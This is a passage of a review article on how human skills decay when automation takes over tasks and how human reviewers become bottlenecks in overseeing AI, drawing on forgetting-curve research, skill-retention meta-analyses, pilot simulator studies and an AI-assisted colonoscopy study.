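# Human skill loss from disuse and humans as the bottleneck in decision-making

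## The two claims and the words needed to discuss them

Human skill loss from disuse is the weakening of an ability that a person has stopped using, often because a machine now does the work. It matters most where people must check the machine or step in when it fails. The idea of the human as a bottleneck concerns the speed and accuracy of these same arrangements. A bottleneck is the step that limits the output of a process, however fast the other steps become. For example, if software drafts a hundred letters an hour and one manager can read ten, the manager is the bottleneck. Engineers and psychologists were writing about both problems in cockpits and process plants by the early 1980s, and AI has since brought them into office work.

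*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses an invented but ordinary case. An organisation uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Its staff review the changes, but an automated analysis service does much of the detailed checking, and does it well. Reviews get faster, fewer changes require anyone to work out what is wrong without help, and keeping every reviewer in practice seems less urgent. Then the analysis service goes down, or the software changes so much that part of it falls outside the checker's tested range. Work continues, because code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it. Under company policy, experienced staff will now do the checking. It is unclear whether they can still recognise the relevant errors, and whether their ability will last until help or retraining arrives.

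The atrophy claim generalises this into a chain of causes. When a machine takes over a task, people practise it less and lose skill. They then catch fewer of the machine's mistakes and do worse when they must take the task back. Any link in this chain can break. Exercises and simulations may replace the lost practice, a second independent check may compensate for the lost skill, and some organisations can postpone the decision until the usual check is working again. Gan and Gan allow for all of this, and accept that the necessary reserve of human skill is sometimes small or zero.

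The claim now circulates widely. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, published in July 2026, asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the feel for a strategic omission. It concludes that a better system can weaken oversight because it leaves the overseer less first-hand work. The article gives benchmark scores for the AI systems but no measurement of anyone's lost skill, so it is more useful as a statement of the claim than as support for it.

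People who use AI at work every day disagree about how much skill loss matters. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some described what the company calls a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may wear away. One engineer sometimes solves a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could certainly do it. Another said they had lost skill but did not mind, expecting it to come back if needed. A third rejected the premise, doubting that programming will ever return to the way it was. Participants reported this themselves, without anonymity, to an employer that sells the tool, so their answers show that some practitioners worry about skill loss but do not establish that it has happened.

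Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) state the claim most bluntly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: "oversight degrades the overseer." They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect a heavier mental load, but it gives less support to the idea that nobody will learn to manage it.

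### The human step as the limit

According to the bottleneck claim, the human step in a process becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. As the machine gets faster, the step where a person reads, decides or signs takes up a larger share of the total time. As it gets more accurate, a person who corrects it is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Both changes put the organisation under pressure to shrink or drop the human step. But a person can slow the process and still prevent errors, as when a reviewer delays every change but catches the one that would have brought the service down.

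*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the speed version at a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change the code) per engineer. The volume of pull requests eventually reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company kept up mostly by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

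So the last link of the chain, the pressure to do without the person, is visible there, but harm is not. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did quick follow-up fixes. He and his colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because such counts miss incidents and code that is merely hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from a single company that is unusually keen on AI. In IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, Darren Meyer, a security researcher at the firm Checkmarx, blames the decline of human review on markets, managers and investors who want software shipped faster.

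The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories of AI research code and found that human review was less common for pull requests with traces of AI authorship, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the paper weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that some of it reflects who submits the code. The paper still reports a general trend of less human review as signs of automation increase.

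Skill loss and the removal of people from decision-making reinforce each other. When an organisation reduces human involvement in decisions, the people who remain get less practice and their skills start to atrophy. They then review more slowly or catch less, which strengthens the case for removing them. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the first half of this loop in product development, where AI is rapidly absorbing the early-career work through which people form their judgement. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) applies the loop to a whole society, arguing that relying on human decisions eventually stops making sense and that people then lose skills such as critical thinking. This is a version of the gradual disempowerment thesis, which holds that people lose influence step by step, without any single catastrophe. It assumes that AI will come to make better decisions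 than people across most of life.

The loop may not occur in every workplace. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the additional reviews were approvals without comment. If a written comment is a fair sign of careful reading, practice at careful review held steady. Practice at writing code probably declined, since by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

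### Terms

Writers on automation use several of the following words loosely. "Deskilling" in particular often covers both losing a skill and failing to gain one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice | After two years with a scanner, a programmer can no longer trace a memory error by hand |
| Deskilling | Skill decay in a working population, caused by automation of the task | Most programmers at a firm lose that ability after the firm adopts the scanner |
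| Never-skilling | Failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training | A new recruit who has only ever read scanner reports never learns to trace the error |
| Cognitive offloading | Use of a device or other outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task | A driver follows a navigation app instead of remembering the route |
| Unaided performance | How well a person does the task when the machine is absent | The share of known errors a reviewer finds with the scanner off |
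| Human in the loop | An arrangement in which a person must approve or take part in a machine's decision | A coding agent has to get permission before it deletes a file |
| Override | A person's rejection or reversal of a machine's decision | A loan officer accepts an applicant whom the software turned down |
| Takeover | A person's resumption of a task that a machine was doing | A pilot flies by hand after the autopilot disconnects |
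| Verification capacity | The ability of people to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check | During a scanner outage, a team still finds most security holes of a given type |

Verification capacity is Gan and Gan's term. The word "specified" matters in its definition because a team may be able to find security holes unaided but be very bad at finding billing errors. The number of reviewers doesn't measure either ability.

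### Bainbridge's ironies

The first full statement of the atrophy claim is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial process control. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, writing four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had prompted calls to remove error-prone operators from such systems. In a 2017 tribute that reuses the title *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch points out that Wiener and Curry had already raised concerns in 1980 about whether pilots retain their skills and how poorly people perform long visual monitoring. Strauch credits Bainbridge with showing how automation changes the operator's role in any automated system.

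The argument starts from a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the rest and take over when the automation fails. Those are the hardest interventions, and automation has removed the practice that prepared people for them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and little wobble, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. Manual skills, especially fine timing, fade without use, and an operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to come when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

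Knowledge of the plant also declines with disuse. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge drew two conclusions that still shape the debate. First, early automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and later generations could not be expected to have those skills, a problem now called never-skilling. Second, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so seldom have to act.

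The same few pages contain much of the bottleneck claim. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person can and take more factors into account, so no operator can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If a person is to follow the details, the computer must use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even where that is technically inferior.

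*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and from observation of industrial plants, and reports no experiment of its own. One of its anecdotes suggests that automation doesn't always make operators passive. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual.

### Three reasons for a missed error

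Suppose a reviewer approves a software change that exposes customer records. The reviewer may have lost the skill needed to find the fault. In that case, they would miss it even with the whole file and a free afternoon, though they would have seen it easily five years ago.

The reviewer may instead have the skill but not have followed the situation. Suppose a colleague removed an access check elsewhere in the program last week, and the new change is dangerous only because of that. This reviewer lacks situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what will follow. Bainbridge called much the same thing "working storage" and counted it among the operator's cognitive skills, separate from manual skill and from long-term knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel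 for the process before taking charge. Watching a screen is a poor substitute for that involvement. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge reported that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

A reviewer with both the skill and the background may still defer to the machine, for example by not looking for problems because the checker raised no warning. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

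An outsider sees the same approved change in all three cases, but the causes develop at different speeds and need different tests. Skill takes months or years to fade. A person can lose track of a situation within a shift and catch up within an hour, and can defer to a machine on the first day of using it. A reviewer's performance on fresh cases, with plenty of time and the machine switched off, measures skill. If performance recovers once the reviewer has had time to catch up on the project, the problem was situation awareness. If the reviewer finds an error alone but misses it when the machine passes the same change as clean, the problem was deference.

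People arguing about oversight often conflate these. The slogan of Mitchell and colleagues covers both skill that wears away through long use and "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked through many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Both are real concerns, but a tired reviewer may be fully competent again after a night's sleep, and a study in which people accept bad advice doesn't show that they could no longer do the work alone.

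### What "biological bottleneck" refers to

The phrase "biological bottleneck" has no settled author. It refers to limits set by the human brain rather than by rules or the way an organisation arranges its work. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) comes close to the phrase when it argues that human cognitive throughput has a "biological ceiling", that economic pressure pushes AI output past it, and that oversight beyond that point is nominal. Danjou, who runs a company with five to twenty AI agents working at once, gives a practitioner's version in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*. Danjou traces the strain this causes to the brain's serial wiring, citing the psychologist Harold Pashler's finding that people cannot choose a response to one task while they are choosing a response to another. Pashler measured delays of milliseconds in laboratory reactions, and Danjou concedes that applying them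 to managing agents is a stretch.

Many human delays come from rules. *The Final Bottleneck*, a February 2026 post about code review, ties the need for people to understand code to the belief that machines cannot be accountable. That need would remain even if people read ten times faster. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by their junior and mid-level colleagues. Any queue for those signatures would depend on the rule and the number of senior engineers, as well as on how fast each of them reads.

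The remedy for a delay depends on its cause. If the cause is a sign-off rule or a shortage of reviewers, a company can rewrite the rule or train more people. But a person can usefully watch a quiet screen for only half an hour, and since a company cannot extend that limit, it has to use shorter watches or alarms. Alarms leave open Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm has failed.

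## How memory and other skills fade without practice

The atrophy claim starts from lost practice, so a good deal depends on how much people lose when they stop practising, and how soon. Psychologists have measured this since about 1880, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after delays of between twenty minutes and 31 days. Ebbinghaus's measure was the time that the first round of learning saved on the second. If a list takes L minutes to learn and L_t minutes to relearn after a delay of t, then

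savings = (L − L_t) / L

Savings of 1 mean that the learner has forgotten nothing. Savings of 0 mean that relearning takes as long as learning did.

### The retention curve

A retention curve plots savings, or some other score, against the time since learning. Ebbinghaus's savings were 58% after about twenty minutes, 34% after a day, 25% after six days and 21% after 31 days. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning. Dros's savings were 32% after a day, close to Ebbinghaus's, but only 4% after 31 days. Two people in an earlier German replication still had savings of 20% and 26% after 31 days. The steep fall on the first day therefore looks reliable, but the amount left after a month varies a lot.

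Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, use a simple formula for a curve of this shape:

savings after time t = (1 + t)^(−a)

The number a sets the speed of forgetting. With t in minutes, a value of 0.15 comes close to Ebbinghaus's results from the first day onwards. Suppose a list took 20 minutes to learn. A day later t is 1,440, the formula gives savings of about 0.34, and relearning takes about 13 minutes. After 31 days t is 44,640, savings are about 0.20, and relearning takes 16 minutes. The first day cost the learner two-thirds of the original work, and the next thirty days cost only another seventh. (The formula is too generous about the first hour, where it gives 54% and Ebbinghaus measured 44%.)

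Murre and Chessa prove that if memory strength grows in proportion to study time, savings equal the fraction of the memory that survives the delay, however well the person knew the material to begin with. Suppose the original learning took L minutes and a fraction f of the memory survives. Relearning only has to replace the missing part, which takes (1 − f) × L minutes, so the time saved is a fraction f of the original learning time.

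Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, report that forgetting follows roughly this shape across many subjects and types of task. But Ebbinghaus's lists were meaningless and he had barely learned them, and studies of more useful skills show a different pattern. If work skills followed the same shape as his lists, most of the damage from automation would come in the first months, and a person would have little more to lose after that.

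### Skills that people use at work

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. Their measure, d, is the change in average performance divided by the spread of scores. A d of −1 means someone in the middle of the group after the break scores at about the 16th percentile of the group's results at the end of training.

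Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, later repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but included only skills that involve physical movement. The table compares the two analyses, using Tatel's accuracy figures.

| Time without practice | All skills: d | Number of results | Motor skills only: d | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
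| Up to a week | −1.01 | 89 | −0.13 | 91 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 | −0.75 | 9 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 | −0.66 | 14 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 | −0.71 | 67 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 | −0.18 | 2 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 | −1.12 | 6 |
| Over a year | −1.27 | 3 | −2.51 | 7 |

(The first figure for all skills leaves out three tests within a day of training, which showed no loss.)

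Neither column falls steadily, because each row pools different tasks and some rows hold very few results. The abstract of the 1998 article gives a loss of 1.4 beyond a year, but its results table gives 1.27, based on three data points. A d of −1.4 puts the average person below about 92% of the newly trained group. The abstract describes this as performing at "less than 92%" of the earlier level, which sounds milder. In both columns, people lose at least one standard deviation when they go more than six months without practice. The columns differ sharply over the first week, where each has about ninety results. Tatel suspects that the gap comes largely from the choice of tasks, since several of the studies in the 1998 analysis had people memorise nonsense syllables.

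The type of task matters too. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, and 0.75 for physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. Skill at real-life tasks faded slightly less than skill at artificial ones (0.93 against 0.98). These averages aren't adjusted for how long people had gone without practice, and the categories overlap. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, continuous tasks seemed to fade faster than tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, probably because so many of the continuous ones were also cognitive.

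*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, is the newest meta-analysis and covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. At those rates, people lose half of their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. On Tatel's fitted line, the loss of accuracy is about half a standard deviation after three months, 1.2 after a year and 2.1 after two years. Some curves fitted the accuracy data better, but Tatel used a straight line because those curves implied that people sometimes regain skill without practice.

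Managers can't use these rates as a timetable. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in the accuracy results and 5% in the speed results, and only 14 of the 493 gaps in the main analysis lasted longer than a year. In medicine, the timing varies widely between skills. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill at managing a patient's airway in an emergency declines within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters declines only after a year. One study in that review reported that orthopaedic residents had completely lost their skill at a simulated shoulder procedure after six months. *Surgery and technical skill decay* likewise finds no single period after which surgical skills fade, partly because simple and complex tasks differ so much.

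The averages may also understate the loss. In 122 of Tatel's results, people did better after a break of more than a week than before it, which is hard to believe. Tatel suggests that some relearned the skill during the test, others traded speed for accuracy, and some had practised during the break without the researchers reporting it.

This evidence has two bigger gaps when applied to people who check machines' work. First, Tatel's meta-analysis covers only skills with a physical component, which excludes reading a contract or a software change for errors. The 1998 figures suggest that such mental skills fade faster, but those figures come largely from laboratory tasks, some as artificial as Ebbinghaus's lists. Second, most of the people tested were beginners. The Australian review found that most studies of skill decay in health care had tested novices or recent graduates. A radiologist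 with twenty years of experience may lose skill far more slowly than a student who passed a course last spring, but the difference can't be estimated from these averages.

### Overlearning, refreshers and relearning

One reason to expect experts to retain more is overlearning, or practising a task beyond the first error-free performance. Reviewers before 1998 often ranked it as the most important influence on retention. Murre and Chessa reanalyse Ebbinghaus's records of reading sets of lists a fixed number of times on one day and learning them to perfection the next. Lists he had not read the day before took 1,270 seconds to learn. Lists he had read 32 times, roughly the number normally needed to master them, took 863 seconds, and lists he had read 64 times took 454. The second 32 readings, all past the point of mastery, saved about as much time as the first 32.

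Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect of overlearning, but just 30 of their results included information about it, and the amount of overlearning varied little. No participant in these studies had overlearned a skill to the extent that people do over a working career.

Refresher practice helps people retain skills, at least manual ones. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, people who kept practising keyhole surgery at home maintained or improved their skills, while a group that was supposed to stop practising declined. Most of the second group warmed up against the rules before the tests at three and six months, typically with two practice runs. The group still showed a clear loss, so a quick warm-up was no substitute for regular practice. In Tatel's data, even occasional chances to perform a skill also reduced the loss of accuracy,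 by about 0.06 standard deviations a month.

How closely practice matches the later task also matters. In the 1998 meta-analysis, people whose later test closely matched their training lost 0.94 standard deviations, while people who faced a changed test lost 2.07, although the second figure is based on only four results. A reviewer who trains with the automated checker on may therefore be poorly prepared to work without it.

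Savings occur with manual skills as well as with syllables. Tatel describes early researchers who taught themselves to type by practicing daily for five months. One tried again after 25 years without practice, and once more after 50, when over 80 years old. People in such studies could rarely match their old performance at the first attempt, but they regained it in less time than they had needed to learn it. Sometimes much of the skill remains even before any relearning. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners tested after a year had kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, though the second figure could be anywhere from 25% to 92%.

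People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* describes an exception. The body automatically corrects its movements when something disturbs them, and people relearn these corrections less well than they first learned them because the old memory interferes with the new one. For most skills, though, a poor score after a long break does not mean that the ability is permanently lost.

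This weakens the atrophy claim, but only where people have time to relearn. A company that knows its checking software will be down for a month can let experienced reviewers spend the first week getting back into practice. The Anthropic engineer who did not mind losing coding skill, because it would come back if needed, was relying on roughly this. Someone who has to give CPR has no time to practise first. Tatel notes that the quality of the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives, however quickly the rescuer improves afterwards. Faster relearning also helps only people who once had the skill. A recruit who has never checked anything without the software needs the full training time. For an organisation planning its reserves, never-skilling is therefore a worse problem than skill decay, even when people who never learned the skill and people who have lost it score equally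 badly on a test.

### Offloading and what it costs

People can also get less practice while still doing a task, because a machine lets them get the result with less mental work. In their 2016 review *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Risko and Gilbert apply the term to setting a phone reminder and even to tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

Writing information down, a form of cognitive offloading, helps people right away but can leave them remembering less once the notes are gone. In *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* (Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist, 2025), people heard sets of two to ten letters and then had to report them. Those who wrote the letters down were more accurate, especially with the longer sets. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* found that offloading improved performance on the task but weakened people's memory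 of the material. In one of its experiments, people warned of a memory test offloaded less and remembered more, but in another, the same warning did not change how much they offloaded.

People are reasonably sensible about what to offload. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, let people save some word pairs on a computer before a test, and they chose the hardest ones. People are worse at judging how much to offload. In the study by Chiappe and colleagues, many people who had started with difficult practice trials kept writing everything down, even when the sets were short. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, paid people more for relying on memory than for using reminders, so that each person had a best mix. Earlier studies of this kind had shown that people systematically depart from that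 mix, and that these errors are associated with mistaken beliefs about their own ability. Ngai and Gilbert report that a five-trial exercise during practice brought choices closer to the best mix.

That matters for the atrophy claim because it makes skill loss less of a free choice. A person who underrates their own memory will use the tool too often and so have fewer chances to find out they were wrong. But these experiments measure memory for particular letters and word pairs. Someone who writes down a shopping list and cannot recite it afterwards never stored the list, and their ability to memorise the next one may be as good as ever. Showing skill decay would take evidence, over months or years, that the general ability declines after many such episodes.

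### Search engines, satnavs and taxi drivers

The most famous finding about offloading to computers is the "Google effect". Sparrow and colleagues reported in 2011 that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI and human abilities compare, cites the study only as the origin of the idea and notes that parts of the work have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project of 2018. Experiments with saved word pairs and written letters support the narrower claim that people remember offloaded material less well, so the argument depends little on Sparrow's study. These experiments don't support the popular claim that search engines have already damaged people's memories.

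Studies of satellite navigation come closer to testing skill decay, because drivers use it for years and researchers can check whether they still find their way without it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that, among 50 drivers, habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory of the kind that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering places. Among the 13 who returned three years later, heavier GPS use was associated with a steeper decline, but in such a small group a few unusual cases could produce the whole trend. Participants also weren't assigned to use or avoid GPS, so drivers whose sense of direction was already failing may have turned to it more.

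Studies of London taxi drivers, who must memorise the layout of the city's streets to get a licence, have examined how practice affects the hippocampus. Maguire and colleagues (2000) scanned 16 licensed drivers and found that the rear part of the hippocampus was larger than in other people, and more so in those who had driven longer. People with a larger rear hippocampus might be more likely to become taxi drivers, so Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed 79 trainees through several years of study. The rear hippocampus grew in the 39 who qualified, but not in those who failed or in a comparison group who never trained. This is good evidence that intensive navigation changes the adult brain. Neither study tested whether the change reverses when a driver switches to following a satnav.

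### The record of older tools

Margondai and colleagues report that the largest meta-analysis on the subject, Benge and Scullin (2025), found a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment among older adults who used technology. It pooled 57 studies with more than 400,000 participants. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if handing mental work to devices wore the mind down in general. Benge and Scullin favour the idea of a "technological reserve", in which using devices helps preserve mental ability, over that of "digital dementia".

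This is strong evidence against any claim that screens and gadgets erode thinking in general. It is weaker evidence against the atrophy claim as stated in section 1. People whose minds are failing tend to give up on new devices, which would produce the same correlation even if the devices had no effect. The outcome is also too broad to show whether a specific skill has faded. A retired accountant could be in excellent cognitive health, helped by years of email and online banking, and still be unable to audit a set of books without software.

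Calculators are a better comparison, since they take over a specific skill that teachers can test. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 classroom studies and Ellington (2003) combined 54. According to Margondai and colleagues, both showed that calculators improved students' operational skills (carrying out calculations) and problem solving. However, Hembree and Dessart found one exception in the fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average students. In Ellington's analysis, the clear gains came when students could also use calculators in the test. When students were tested without them, which measures unaided performance, the results were mixed, although calculators did no harm.

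Two large bodies of research mostly found no damage from an offloading tool. But schools kept teaching arithmetic alongside the calculator, and students kept practising, often on harder problems than they could have managed by hand. The calculator studies show that a tool need not displace practice. They provide little evidence about adults who stop doing a task altogether because a machine now does it. The meta-analyses of disuse are more relevant to those adults.

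### Essays written with a chatbot

Generative AI is too new for studies that span decades, and the early studies are weak. The best known is a preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. The researchers recorded the writers' brain activity with EEG, which uses sensors on the scalp. According to Margondai and colleagues, the more outside support a person had, the weaker the connections between brain regions were. The people who used the language model felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from the text they had just produced.

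Kohrs and colleagues (2026) have since documented problems in the study's data analysis and reporting in a published comment, and Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most". Even if every figure held up, the study would be thin evidence of skill loss. A brain doing less work while a machine writes is an example of offloading, and people have little reason to be able to quote a sentence they did not compose. To show decay, researchers would have to find that the same people later wrote worse without help than they used to.

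Two other early studies have a similar limit. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI, and those who trusted it more reported less critical thinking. Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially among the youngest. Both findings are correlations, and people who dislike checking things may be more willing to trust a chatbot.

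Generative AI might still turn out differently from the calculator. Older tools stored information and did calculations, but people still had to decide what to write, which sum to do and how the parts of an argument fit together. A language model can also compose, and it adapts to whatever the user asks for next, so the person may have no harder task left to practise. Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support. If it is correct, people who let a model compose for them for a year or two will lose some of their ability to compose unaided, while people who use one only to look things up or check their work will not.

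## Pilots, doctors and accountants who work with automation

Most people in the skill-decay experiments were beginners who had stopped practising. An airline captain, by contrast, has flown for decades and still flies regularly, but a computer does much of the steering and navigating. To find out whether such an expert has lost skill, researchers need to test them with the automation off and compare the result with their performance before it was introduced. Surveys such as *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) don't measure this loss, only how specialists, in this case lung doctors, view the risk.

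### Pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and steps through the planned route. Each pilot flew into an airport that was new to most of them, while the researchers varied how much automation was on. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out orders but offered no advice.

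The pilots still flew well by hand. In the hardest condition, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Only two of the 16 said they practised this way at least sometimes. On the arrival, they went off course on only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven of 48 cases and an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in five. With the autopilot on, they made no course errors, four speed errors and one altitude error, and the differences were not statistically significant.

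Pilots flew worst by hand when part of the automation was still running. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but in only two of 32 with everything off. Casner and colleagues also saw elevated speed errors on the arrival, and suspected that pilots had trouble with the automatic throttle when the autopilot was off.

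Navigation went much worse. All 16 pilots had once trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. They remembered how to work the equipment, and 15 tuned the beacon correctly, but many then lost track of the flight. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Some read an altitude aloud from the chart but never descended to it. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

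The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify a faulty instrument, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong. But when one altimeter began to lag, only 11 of the 16 checked it against another, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots trusted them until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

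These pilots had kept their steering skill but were weaker at knowing where they were, what came next and which instrument to believe. A person who supervises an automated system needs those weaker skills most. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others with a similar result, in which trained pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their grasp of procedures. Arthur and colleagues also found larger average losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

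But nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they moved to automated cockpits, and the study had no comparison group that flew without automation. It measured only how well the pilots perform unaided, so any loss of skill has to be inferred. That inference is fairly safe for beacon navigation, which every pilot had learned and then stopped using, but weaker for instrument failures. Three pilots did not recall much early training with puzzling instrument readings, and the pilots who still practised them at their airline did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unfamiliar ones.

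About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were on something else 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the evidence is tentative because the study had only 16 pilots. An easily distracted pilot might also daydream on autopilot and make mistakes by hand without the daydreaming causing the mistakes.

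Finer measurements do show that hand-flying skill fades. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand and recorded how far they strayed from the radio beams that mark the path to the runway. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues had also linked manual handling to recent flying, and Casner and colleagues compare the lapses in both studies to "rustiness". A pilot can stray further from the centre of the beam than before and still land safely, so these findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation.

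Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison leaves the role of automation unclear. Long-haul crews spend many hours on autopilot, but they also make far fewer landings each month than short-haul crews. The short-haul pilots flew more precisely even though they had autopilots too. This suggests that automation does little harm to hand-flying as long as pilots still get enough practice on the job, and that a sparse flying schedule could make pilots rusty even in a simple aircraft.

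### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the lining of the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so researchers can compare the same doctors' rates before and after AI was introduced.

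*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial, in which the system switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study covered 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI and 648 from the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 procedures, while the doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

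The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI arrived, a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma (the share of examinations that found one divided by the share that did not) were about 31% lower, an odds ratio of 0.69 with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

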